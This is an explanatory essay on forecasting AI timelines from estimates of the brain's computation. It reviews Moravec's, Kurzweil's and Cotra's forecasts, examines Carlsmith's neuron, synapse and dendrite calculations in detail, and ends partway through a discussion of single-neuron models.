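# Forecasting AI from the brain's computing power, and how much neuroscience that requires

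## From the brain's computing power to a date for AI

The human brain is the only known system with human abilities, and for about fifty years some forecasters have used it to guess when machines will match them. They estimate how much computation the brain performs, work out how much a comparable machine would need, and project the falling price of computing to find the year when somebody could afford that machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way from the 1970s on. The best-known modern version is "biological anchors", a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

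The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on numbers stored in a computer. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs per second, so a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs roughly 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. Figures this large are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible as enough to match the brain, a range of four orders of magnitude. Earlier authors count "operations" or "instructions" per second, often in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). These units are not quite the same as FLOP/s, but the difference is small compared with that range.

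The brain's signalling cells, called neurons, send each other brief electrical impulses called spikes, which arrive at connections called synapses. None of this looks much like arithmetic on stored numbers. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, puts the totals at 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Estimates of the brain's activity often count each arrival of one spike at one synapse (a "spike through synapse"). Forecasters ultimately want to estimate brain FLOP/s, the FLOP/s that would be enough, with the right software, to do what the human brain does. Carlsmith stresses that this figure does not require the brain to perform anything like a FLOP, and that it isn't a minimum, since a machine might do the same tasks with fewer FLOP/s.

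Getting from there to a year takes four links.

1. **How much computation does the brain perform?** The evidence is neuroscience: how many synapses there are, how often neurons fire, how much of the detail inside a cell matters to what the brain can do.
2. **How much does a machine of equal ability need while it works?** This is its running compute. Using brain FLOP/s unchanged assumes that engineers' designs will be about as efficient as evolution's, and only machine learning can show whether they are.
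3. **How much does it take to produce that machine?** This is its training compute, the total used to turn an untrained system into a capable one. The evidence is again machine learning, mostly the record of past training runs.
4. **When can somebody afford it?** Here the evidence is mainly economic: the price of chips and the size of the budgets. Machine learning has a part in it too, because better algorithms lower the bill.

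Neuroscience provides only the starting number, an estimate of the brain's computing power. The early forecasters mostly went straight from that estimate to the price of computers, without accounting separately for training.

### The early forecasts

Moravec came to the question through robot vision. In the early 1970s he was trying to make a computer at Stanford see in stereo, but the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He compared switching in the brain with switching in electronic circuits and estimated that the brain performs about 10¹² operations per second. The computers that AI researchers used performed about 10⁶. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec argued that engineers could close this millionfold gap in ten years with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, at a cost of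 a few billion dollars.

Nobody started such a programme. Moravec's next versions, which he called "more sedate" in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), predicted human competence in a multimillion-dollar computer in twenty years. By his 1988 book *Mind Children*, a comparison between the retina and computer-vision programs had raised his estimate to 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second. He predicted that if computing kept improving at its past rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. (The researcher Paul Christiano quotes this prediction in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021); Moravec's own later recollections put the personal computer's price at $10,000.) By 1998 he had changed how he scaled up from the retina and raised his estimate to 10¹⁴, which he expected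 cheap machines to reach in the 2020s.

Moravec's predicted date for AI slipped from the 1980s to the 2020s mostly because he came to assume a buyer with a much smaller budget. Between the mid-1970s and 1998, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, while the budget he had in mind fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of more than a million. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months to two years, the higher estimate delays the date by 10 to 13 years and the smaller budget delays it by 30 to 40.

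Others made the same argument with different numbers. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used estimates of the brain's processing power to predict when the hardware would be available, discussed ways of getting the software, and made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), took about 10¹⁶ calculations per second as enough to reproduce the brain's functions and expected human-level machine intelligence by 2029. Kurzweil relied heavily on trends. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined his forecasts from 1999 and found that Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, was a key input to a much grander law of accelerating change, supported mainly by Kurzweil's own expertise.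 They also had volunteers score his predictions, which did surprisingly well, although Kurzweil's own scoring of them was very inaccurate.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has kept nearly the same date for human-level AI for well over a decade. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reports that he expected it around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. *Lessons from Shane Legg* (Buteau), a compilation of his remarks and not a strong source, traces the date to about 2001 and a projection of when computers would match the brain. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*, Legg gave even odds for 2028 on his blog in 2011 and still did in 2023. More recently, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he has given the same odds for "minimal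 AGI", meaning an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

Legg expected computers capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to be commonplace by 2020, which was much too optimistic. By Carlsmith's figures, the Fugaku supercomputer reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that year and cost around a billion dollars. Yet the forecast date for AI did not change, so either other considerations had come to support it or it had never depended very closely on the hardware.

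### Did Moravec forecast human-level AI for 2010?

How good the method looks in hindsight depends partly on what Moravec predicted in 1988. If he forecast human-level AI for 2010, he was wrong, but if he forecast it for about 2028, it is too early to tell.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky read Moravec more harshly. His essay opens with an invented conversation in which Moravec announces strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts" because supercomputers will by then perform 10 trillion operations per second. Christiano replied in the comments that this was uncharitable and probably a misreading. He read Moravec as expecting AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Another commenter, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, skimmed the book and found a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years" and a claim that machines would surpass people in every important way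 within fifty years. When a commenter cited the 1998 essay, Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might by then have been revising a forecast that had come to look unlikely after ten more years.

The evidence favours Christiano. In his 1998 preface, Moravec wrote that *Mind Children* had scheduled humanlike performance for personal computers "in forty years". People can remember their own predictions too favourably, but the heading that Kokotajlo found in the 1988 text agrees with the preface. Moravec also had a reason for ignoring the supercomputer date. He argued that nobody would tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. Supercomputers would go to physical simulations, and AI would have to wait until a machine with the brain's power cost about $1,000. Yudkowsky's version still has some basis, because in the late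 1970s Moravec had forecast a multimillion-dollar computer with human competence by about the turn of the century, though he had abandoned that forecast by 1988.

*Mind Children* forecast hardware progress well, but no machine of human ability arrived when hardware reached either of the book's targets. Moravec points to a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that passed 10 trillion operations per second in 2004 for about six million dollars. Yudkowsky dates the crossing to 2008, which is still in time. The $1,000 target also seems to have been reached early. Carlsmith prices a V100, a chip used for AI, at about $10,000 for 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2020, which comes to 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1,000, counting only the chip.

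### Hardware is not software

The standard objection to these forecasts is that a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing without a program, and writing the program might be the hard part. John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked, held a strong form of this view in the 1970s. He thought existing computers were already good enough and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

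Moravec replied in the 1998 essay that the power of computers in general grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because the field bought more and cheaper machines instead of faster ones. He argued that AI had therefore "marked time" for thirty years, and that its slow progress was little evidence of how hard the software was. After 1990 the power per program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vans across the country.

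In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that the successes Moravec listed came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power limited progress there. Those researchers had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew about the world, and Hanson asked why progress on these should follow computer speed. He also asked whether Moravec would want to fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers, as Moravec's argument seemed to imply.

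Moravec answered with a small model. He assumed that a baseline computer starts at 100 MIPS, that human performance takes 100 million MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves each year. The gap is a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings, so a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would succeed in year 20. Ten researchers with $10-million-a-year supercomputers would have enough power in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could finish the necessary trial and error by then. On these assumptions, if the brain needed ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the wait would grow by only a bit over three years.

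Moravec wrote that under current circumstances "computer power is the pacing factor for AI", but he conceded that if a few researchers got 100 trillion operations per second overnight, which was his own estimate for the brain, other bottlenecks would come to the fore. So even he saw hardware as a condition for the research to succeed, and expected the research itself to take time. He thought that time would be bearable because evolution had produced intelligence in a limited number of trials (no more than about 10¹⁸, he guessed), and engineering had already repeated much of that process. In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, he treated cleverness and computing power as substitutes for each other. Very abstract programs might produce humanlike intelligence on existing computers, but finding them could take geniuses lifetimes of work.

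Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to the software, arguing that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain and copy its methods. Doing so requires knowing how the brain works, which takes far more neuroscience than the rough count of operations needed to estimate the hardware.

### From running a machine to training one

Machine learning changed this argument, because in most modern AI nobody writes the program that does the task. Developers start with an untrained system and adjust it over a huge number of examples or attempts until it performs well. Carlsmith points out that training is a way to convert computing power and data into programs that nobody would know how to write directly. If developers have the data, they can therefore use computing power to obtain some of the knowledge that Hanson's researchers expected to encode by hand.

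Training an AI system can take far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition system, which uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played roughly five million games against itself in training. A forecast based only on the computation needed to run a system leaves out training. Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998, when he imagined factories where computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own would train the software once and copy it into every robot. But he did not include that factor when he estimated his date for AI.

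Forecasters can use training compute to estimate, at least roughly, how hard it will be to get the software. The brain's computing power still enters the estimate, because training a system means running it many times, so a system that takes a lot of compute to run also takes a lot to train.

Open Philanthropy wanted that calculation because it was making grants to reduce the risks from advanced AI, and which grants make sense depends on how soon such AI might arrive. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now head of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested some arguments about the brain's computation. Carlsmith's report grew out of the organisation's attempt to check them, and he consulted more than thirty experts. Cotra, a senior researcher there, used his range as an input to her own report. Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* that Open Philanthropy had asked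 for her report to learn when human-level AI would arrive.

Cotra set out to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her biological anchors are quantities from biology, such as the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, used to guess how much compute it would take to train such an AI. For Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the central question is how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when that will be cheap enough for someone to do it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he estimated that the cost at the time of writing was, at the high end, around a million trillion dollars.

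This change weakens the old objection but doesn't remove it. As Karnofsky acknowledges, the method assumes that computing power is the bottleneck, so that transformative AI would probably follow once somebody could pay for the training. A developer would still need to hire researchers, run experiments and, perhaps hardest of all, find a way to give the system the enormous number of tries it needs at a task such as original science.

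## Estimating the brain's computation from neurons and synapses

Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a machine to do any cognitive task that the human brain can do. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour of reading its description, and reviewing, within a week, a paper submitted to *Nature* about as well as an average reviewer. Only the machine's inputs and outputs count, so whether it would be conscious doesn't affect the estimate. He considers four methods. One starts from parts of the brain whose function computers can approximate, another from the brain's energy budget, and a third from its internal communication. He puts the most weight on the fourth, the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.

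### Enough, minimum and equivalent

Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computation are not minimums, which he explains by comparing the problem to building a brick bridge across a river with one old bridge to learn from. If the old bridge is brick, the builder can count the bricks. If it is steel, the builder can try to work out how many bricks could replace that much steel. In either case, the builder might become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough. But one bridge doesn't show how efficiently bridges can be built, so the minimum could be far lower. Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, expected the estimates to be close to the minimum for at least some tasks, ones that the brain performs with close to maximal efficiency and that take up most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate that claim.

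Forecasters often talk about the computing power "equivalent" to the brain, but this is hard to define, just as the number of bricks equivalent to a steel bridge depends on what the bricks are for. "Equivalent" could mean the fewest FLOP/s that would do all the brain's tasks, but studying one brain can't establish that minimum. It could mean the fewest for a machine that works the way the brain does, but the number then depends on how similar the machine must be. It could also mean the fewest for a machine that engineers or a training process could actually find, which raises questions about machine learning that neuroscience can't answer. Carlsmith also considers comparisons between the brain and a manufactured computer, and thinks they either reduce to one of these meanings or have problems of their own.

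A forecaster would most like to know about the machines that training could find. Carlsmith leaves that question out on purpose.

### Why model only the signals?

The computing power needed to model a brain depends on the level of detail. The estimates in Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation, which Carlsmith reviews, range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that simulates the random behaviour of single molecules.

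Carlsmith narrows this down by looking at what passes between cells. A process inside a cell can matter to how well the brain performs a task only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that takes in the same signals and sends out the right ones can therefore stand in for the cell, even if it leaves out most of the chemistry inside. A model of the whole brain needs such a stand-in for every cell that contributes to the brain's tasks. The total then has three parts:

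**Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling**

Standard neuron signalling covers the effect of spikes at synapses and the process that determines whether each neuron fires a spike of its own. Learning covers the lasting changes that experience makes to neurons and synapses. The last term covers everything else, such as chemicals that drift between groups of cells and signals from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

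The argument limits what a model has to reproduce, but it doesn't show that reproducing it takes little computation. Getting from a short input to a short output can take a great deal. Carlsmith's example is RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits. Finding its two prime factors took about 900 years of processor time, spread over many cores. Carlsmith says neurons don't seem to be factoring large numbers, but the example shows why he still has to look at how complicated a neuron's response to its inputs is.

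### The sum for synapses

When a neuron fires, a spike travels along its output fibre, the axon, to the synapses. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the voltage across the next neuron's membrane. If the voltage crosses a threshold, that neuron fires too. The strength of the synapse, called its "weight", determines how far a spike moves the voltage.

Carlsmith takes about 10¹¹ neurons, with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, and multiplies:

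- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second
- 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The low figure of 1 FLOP comes from the simplest description of a synapse. If a spike matters only because it changes the next neuron's voltage by a certain amount, a computer can model it with a single addition. This addition doesn't need to be very precise. A standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers, while one study that Carlsmith cites found at least 4.7 bits of information in the strength of a synapse. He guesses that 8 bits would be enough.

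Real synapses are more complicated. They release their chemicals at random, so a spike sometimes has no effect, and the change in voltage builds up and fades instead of happening at once. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike to capture this gradual change. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOP covers this and leaves some room for complications he might have missed.

Both figures assume that modeling a synapse takes no computation while no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time-step. At 1,000 steps a second, that makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, which must be multiplied by the FLOP per update. Carlsmith treats this mostly as a matter of engineering, because a simulation can update neurons at every time-step and synapses only when a spike arrives. If he is wrong, the computation required could rise by a few orders of magnitude.

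### The sum for neurons

Deciding whether neurons fire may take roughly as much computation as processing synapses, even though there are 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons. In this estimate, a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives, at most about once a second, while a model of a neuron may have to compute whether it fires a thousand times a second.

Carlsmith's summary of his report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), allots 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to each neuron. Three models from the full report show what that much computation would make possible.

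| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, single compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1,200,000 | about 10¹⁷ |

Many artificial neural networks use a ReLU, a simple function that outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Eugene Izhikevich's model uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model uses differential equations to describe ion currents through the membrane, and its single-compartment version ignores the cell's shape.

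Carlsmith thinks that running a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron would be overkill, and he expects many computational neuroscientists to agree. Part of his evidence is that simpler models predict real neurons' behavior fairly well. In one review he cites, they predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, a common type of neuron in the cortex. He also describes a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, which keeps up a rhythm that moves the muscles. Simulated versions with very different synapse strengths and cell properties behave almost identically, so a model may not need to match those details exactly.

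This evidence has gaps. In the pyramidal-cell experiments, researchers injected current directly into the cell bodies of neurons outside the living brain. That bypasses the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its inputs. Researchers disagree about whether modeling dendrites takes much more computation. The crab circuit moves smoothly between different rhythms, which most computer models of it cannot do, according to Eve Marder, who studies it. Cells that simple models handle badly would not appear on a list of successes.

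A model may also be able to use less computation. Christiano suggested that it could collect a neuron's inputs over a period and then work out all its spikes for that period together, instead of checking at every time step whether the neuron fires.

For learning, Carlsmith budgets another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse, and he expects the other signals to add little. Critics could challenge both judgements. The three budgets of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s each add up to 3 × 10¹⁷, which he rounds down to 10¹⁷ because the difference is only half an order of magnitude.

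### How firm are the inputs?

The range for synapses covers four orders of magnitude. Two come from uncertainty about the FLOP per spike, one from the number of synapses, and one from the firing rate.

The figure of 10¹¹ neurons rounds up the 86 billion that Azevedo and colleagues reported in 2009. Their method, the isotropic fractionator, breaks up preserved brain tissue in detergent, which bursts the cell membranes but leaves the nuclei intact. Researchers then estimate the number of nuclei floating in a known volume of liquid. According to *All brains are made of this* (2014), the method gives results similar to those of stereology, an older method that estimates cell numbers from tissue samples.

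In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the mathematician Alain Goriely argues that the data cannot support the figure of 86 billion neurons, which comes from the brains of four men. Their mean was 86.1 billion and the standard deviation was 8.1 billion, so the 95% margin of error is 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, and the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he could find used the same method on the brains of five elderly women, and it puts the average between 61 and 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter on average, but the heavier brains among the five did not clearly have more neurons, and nobody has explained the gap between the two counts.

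The difference between 61 and 99 billion neurons matters little for Carlsmith's purposes, because it is a factor of 1.6, or about a fifth of an order of magnitude.

Synapses are harder to count than neurons. They are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them, and they start to decay soon after death. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found lie between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

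More recent publications suggest that the bottom of this range is too low. The review *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* (2022) gives about 10¹⁴ spines for the human cortex alone, or about 6,000 for each of its roughly 16 billion neurons. Spines are small outgrowths of dendrites, and most carry a synapse. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre. At that density, 10¹⁴ synapses would fit into about 150 cubic centimetres, much less than the volume of the cortex. A total of a few times 10¹⁴ synapses for the whole brain therefore looks more likely than 10¹⁴.

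The method of calculation also affects the estimate a little. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and halves the result, because each synapse connects two neurons. Halving is correct only if the count per neuron includes both the synapses a neuron makes and those it receives.

Carlsmith's estimate differs most from earlier ones in its average firing rate. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and Bostrom's 1998 estimate used 100 as the average, which is partly why it reached 10¹⁷ operations per second. With Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom's estimate would be 100 to 1,000 times lower.

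In recordings from living animals, neurons mostly fire between 0.01 and 10 times per second. These recordings may overstate the average firing rate, because the usual methods tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

He gives most weight to an argument from energy. After a spike, a neuron has to pump ions back across its membrane, which uses up ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. In 2003, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated that each spike uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, a figure that *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* (2021) still uses. The brain's energy supply therefore limits how often its neurons can spike. Lennie calculated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 under assumptions that all tended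 to underestimate the energy used. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

This argument has become somewhat weaker since 2020. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (2025) reports that spikes use significantly less energy than the standard budgets assume, because only 25% more sodium enters the cell than the theoretical minimum. If each spike uses less energy, the brain can fire more of them on the same supply. But the review also says that researchers may have underestimated the energy used to recycle materials at synapses, which would lower the estimated firing rate. If a spike used a third of the energy Lennie thought, and nothing else changed, his estimate of 0.16 spikes per second would rise to about 0.5, still well inside Carlsmith's range. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity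 for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (2025) uses energy to estimate a whole-brain average of about 1 spike per second, at the top of that range.

A remaining weakness is that Lennie's figures cover only the cortex, which has about 19% of the brain's neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024). Some experts Carlsmith consulted used averages as high as 10 spikes per second. If they are right, the upper end of the range for synapses rises to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

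The inputs are unlikely to all be at their maximums at once, though. A spike uses energy at each synapse it reaches, so a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron may not have enough energy to sustain a high firing rate. Carlsmith raises this possibility in a note but does not use it to narrow his range.

No experiment measures how many FLOP a spike is worth. The number depends on which details of a synapse matter to the brain's tasks, and for most circuits neuroscientists don't know what the task is. They also can't record all the inputs to a neuron at once in a living animal. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A shortage of FLOP/s did not seem to be the obstacle.

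Better instruments might not be enough to fix this. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, an old chip whose workings they could observe and manipulate completely. They found interesting patterns in the data, but the methods did not produce a meaningful description of how the chip processes information.

Because there is so little evidence, experts' answers depend heavily on where they start. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that anything can safely be left out. Carlsmith, who is closer to the first group, argues that being unable to rule out a very large budget is no reason to make it the best guess. This seems right, but it doesn't show that a small budget should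 be the best guess either. He bases that conclusion on direct evidence about simple models and on the opinions of experts.

### What Carlsmith concludes

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. For one type of brain model, his median is about 10¹⁵. These estimates are his own judgments after weighing all four methods, so the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is not a statistical confidence interval, and he gives some probability to values far above it.

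Carlsmith finds the reasons to go below the mechanistic range more convincing than the reasons to go above it. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so it may not be necessary to model every neuron and synapse. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable parts, within tight limits on space and energy, and could never redesign it from scratch. Applying a similar method to a manufactured computer, by modelling its parts one by one, could also overestimate its FLOP/s. The true figure could instead lie above the range if precise timing matters, if dendrites or learning require much more computation than he allows, or if the counts of synapses or spikes are too low. He admits that his question favours low answers to some extent, since it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

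The choice of experts may also have favoured low answers. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty people, mostly neuroscientists, with some physicists and machine-learning researchers, and did not try to get a representative sample. Whom he interviewed depended on factors such as willingness to talk, recommendations from other experts, and connections to his professional circle. He thinks it plausible that these factors correlate with sympathy for lower estimates. Several experts added that views on this subject, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling or from the tradition in which a scientist trained. Carlsmith describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations. If the experts he consulted did lean towards low estimates, that would be a reason to raise his own, though nobody can say by how much.

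### What FLOP/s leaves out

A computer also needs memory to store numbers and enough bandwidth to move them to its arithmetic units, which otherwise sit idle. Carlsmith focuses on FLOP/s mainly because Cotra's forecast needed that figure, and he assumes sufficient memory and bandwidth. His understanding is that FLOP/s are often not the main bottleneck in AI or in brain modelling.

Memory could easily be a tighter limit than computing speed. Ten of the V100 chips that Carlsmith uses for comparison would supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about $100,000. Storing a single 8-bit weight for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes, far more than ten such chips can hold. Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store all the synaptic weights in a large brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time-step. Neither the memory figure nor the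 FLOP/s figure is a minimum for AI, because an AI system doesn't have to store one number per synapse or perform one addition per spike.

Moving data also takes a lot of energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) reports that adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. The brain avoids much of this data movement because it keeps its long-term memory in the same place as its processing, largely in the synapses. Two computers with the same FLOP/s can therefore differ greatly in how well they would run a model of a brain, so Carlsmith warns against using his estimates to conclude that any particular computer could match a brain.

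## Dendrites, learning and glia: what could change the estimate

Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s assumes that a fairly simple model can predict when a neuron fires, that learning takes at most about 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse, and that the brain's other signals add little computation. Neuroscientists disagree about all three assumptions. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to model a neuron's firing, and learning one of the largest in the whole estimate. Eric Jonas, one of the experts he consulted, thought dendrites alone could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude more computation than a model that just adds up a neuron's inputs.

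### Dendrites

The simplest models treat dendrites as wires that carry every input to the cell body, where the neuron adds them up and fires if the total is high enough. In real dendrites, shape and electrical resistance make inputs interact, and channels in the membrane can produce spikes within the dendrite itself. In 2017, Moore and colleagues recorded from dendrites in living animals and found that these spikes were five times as frequent as spikes in the cell body during deep sleep and ten times as frequent while the animals explored. They suggested that dendritic spikes might use most of the energy in neural tissue, which would suggest that the spikes do something useful. It would also leave less energy for spikes in the cell body, so it could lower the estimated firing rate.

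Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, described an unusual kind of dendritic spike in human brain tissue. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, these calcium-based spikes are largest when the input just reaches the threshold, and they shrink when the input is stronger. This lets a dendrite compute "exclusive or" (XOR), responding to either of two inputs but not to both. One input just reaches the threshold and triggers a full spike, while both together overshoot it and trigger a weak one. A cell that only adds up excitatory inputs can't do this, because two inputs always excite it more than one. Researchers used to think that XOR needed a network with more than one layer.

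This is good evidence against treating a neuron as a single point. It is much weaker evidence about how much computation it takes to match a neuron, because a computer can also compute XOR in a few operations. The estimate depends on how many such functions a neuron computes, and how often.

Dario Amodei suggested a limit on how much computation dendrites could add. He thinks that many forms of dendritic computation amount to adding up the inputs to one part of the dendritic tree and then applying a nonlinear function (one whose output isn't proportional to its input) to the sum. Because dendrites form a tree, a neuron can't have more of these functions than it has inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear function. A point neuron then needs 1,010 FLOP per time step. Dividing the inputs among ten dendritic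 branches, each with its own function, raises the total to 1,120. Even a separate function for every input would require only about eleven times as many FLOP as the point neuron.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the comparison assumes a model that processes every input at every time step, whereas his own estimate for synapses counts only the spikes that arrive. If 1,000 synapses each receive one spike per second, about one spike arrives per millisecond, and at the low end of his estimate it requires 1 FLOP. Computing 100 dendritic functions every millisecond would require far more. The total would still come to only about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, if each of 10¹¹ neurons had 100 branches, with each branch requiring 11 FLOP per update and updated 1,000 times a second. A thousand branches per neuron would raise the total to about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

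Many published models work with far fewer branches. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) used a two-layer network to imitate a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron. The first layer represented the dendrites and the second represented the cell body. This network explained 94% of the variance in the simulated neuron's output, compared with 82% for a single layer. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) predicted the voltage of another simulated neuron with more than 90% accuracy, using one nonlinear function for the whole dendritic tree.

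### A deep network to imitate one neuron

The most striking evidence for a much higher figure comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), by Beniaguev, Segev and London. They simulated a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex in detail, sent random spikes to its synapses, and recorded its voltage and when it fired. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict both from the incoming spikes, millisecond by millisecond.

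The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. According to the 2020 preprint that Carlsmith used, it explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage, and its spike predictions had an AUC of 0.9911. AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike higher than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing would give 0.5.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors at the synapses. The current they let through depends on the local voltage, and its effect lasts a long time, so what one spike does depends on recent activity nearby. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

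Carlsmith used the network's structure to calculate how much computation it requires. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in each of 128 channels, which takes about 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions. The other six layers take about 3.4 million of each. The total is roughly 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, that is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than four orders of magnitude above the top of his range.

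He did not treat this as strong evidence because it was a single unpublished result at the time, the network had to make very precise predictions, and Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, their networks' performance had almost levelled off at four layers. But dropping three layers would save less than a fifth of the computation, because most of it is in the first layer.

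*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a different design for imitating the same simulated cell, and this design saved far more. The earlier network keeps no memory between steps, so it has to process a stretch of past input again at every step. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead has memory units, which are numbers that fade at different rates. At each step, a small network with one hidden layer updates them from the new input and their previous values.

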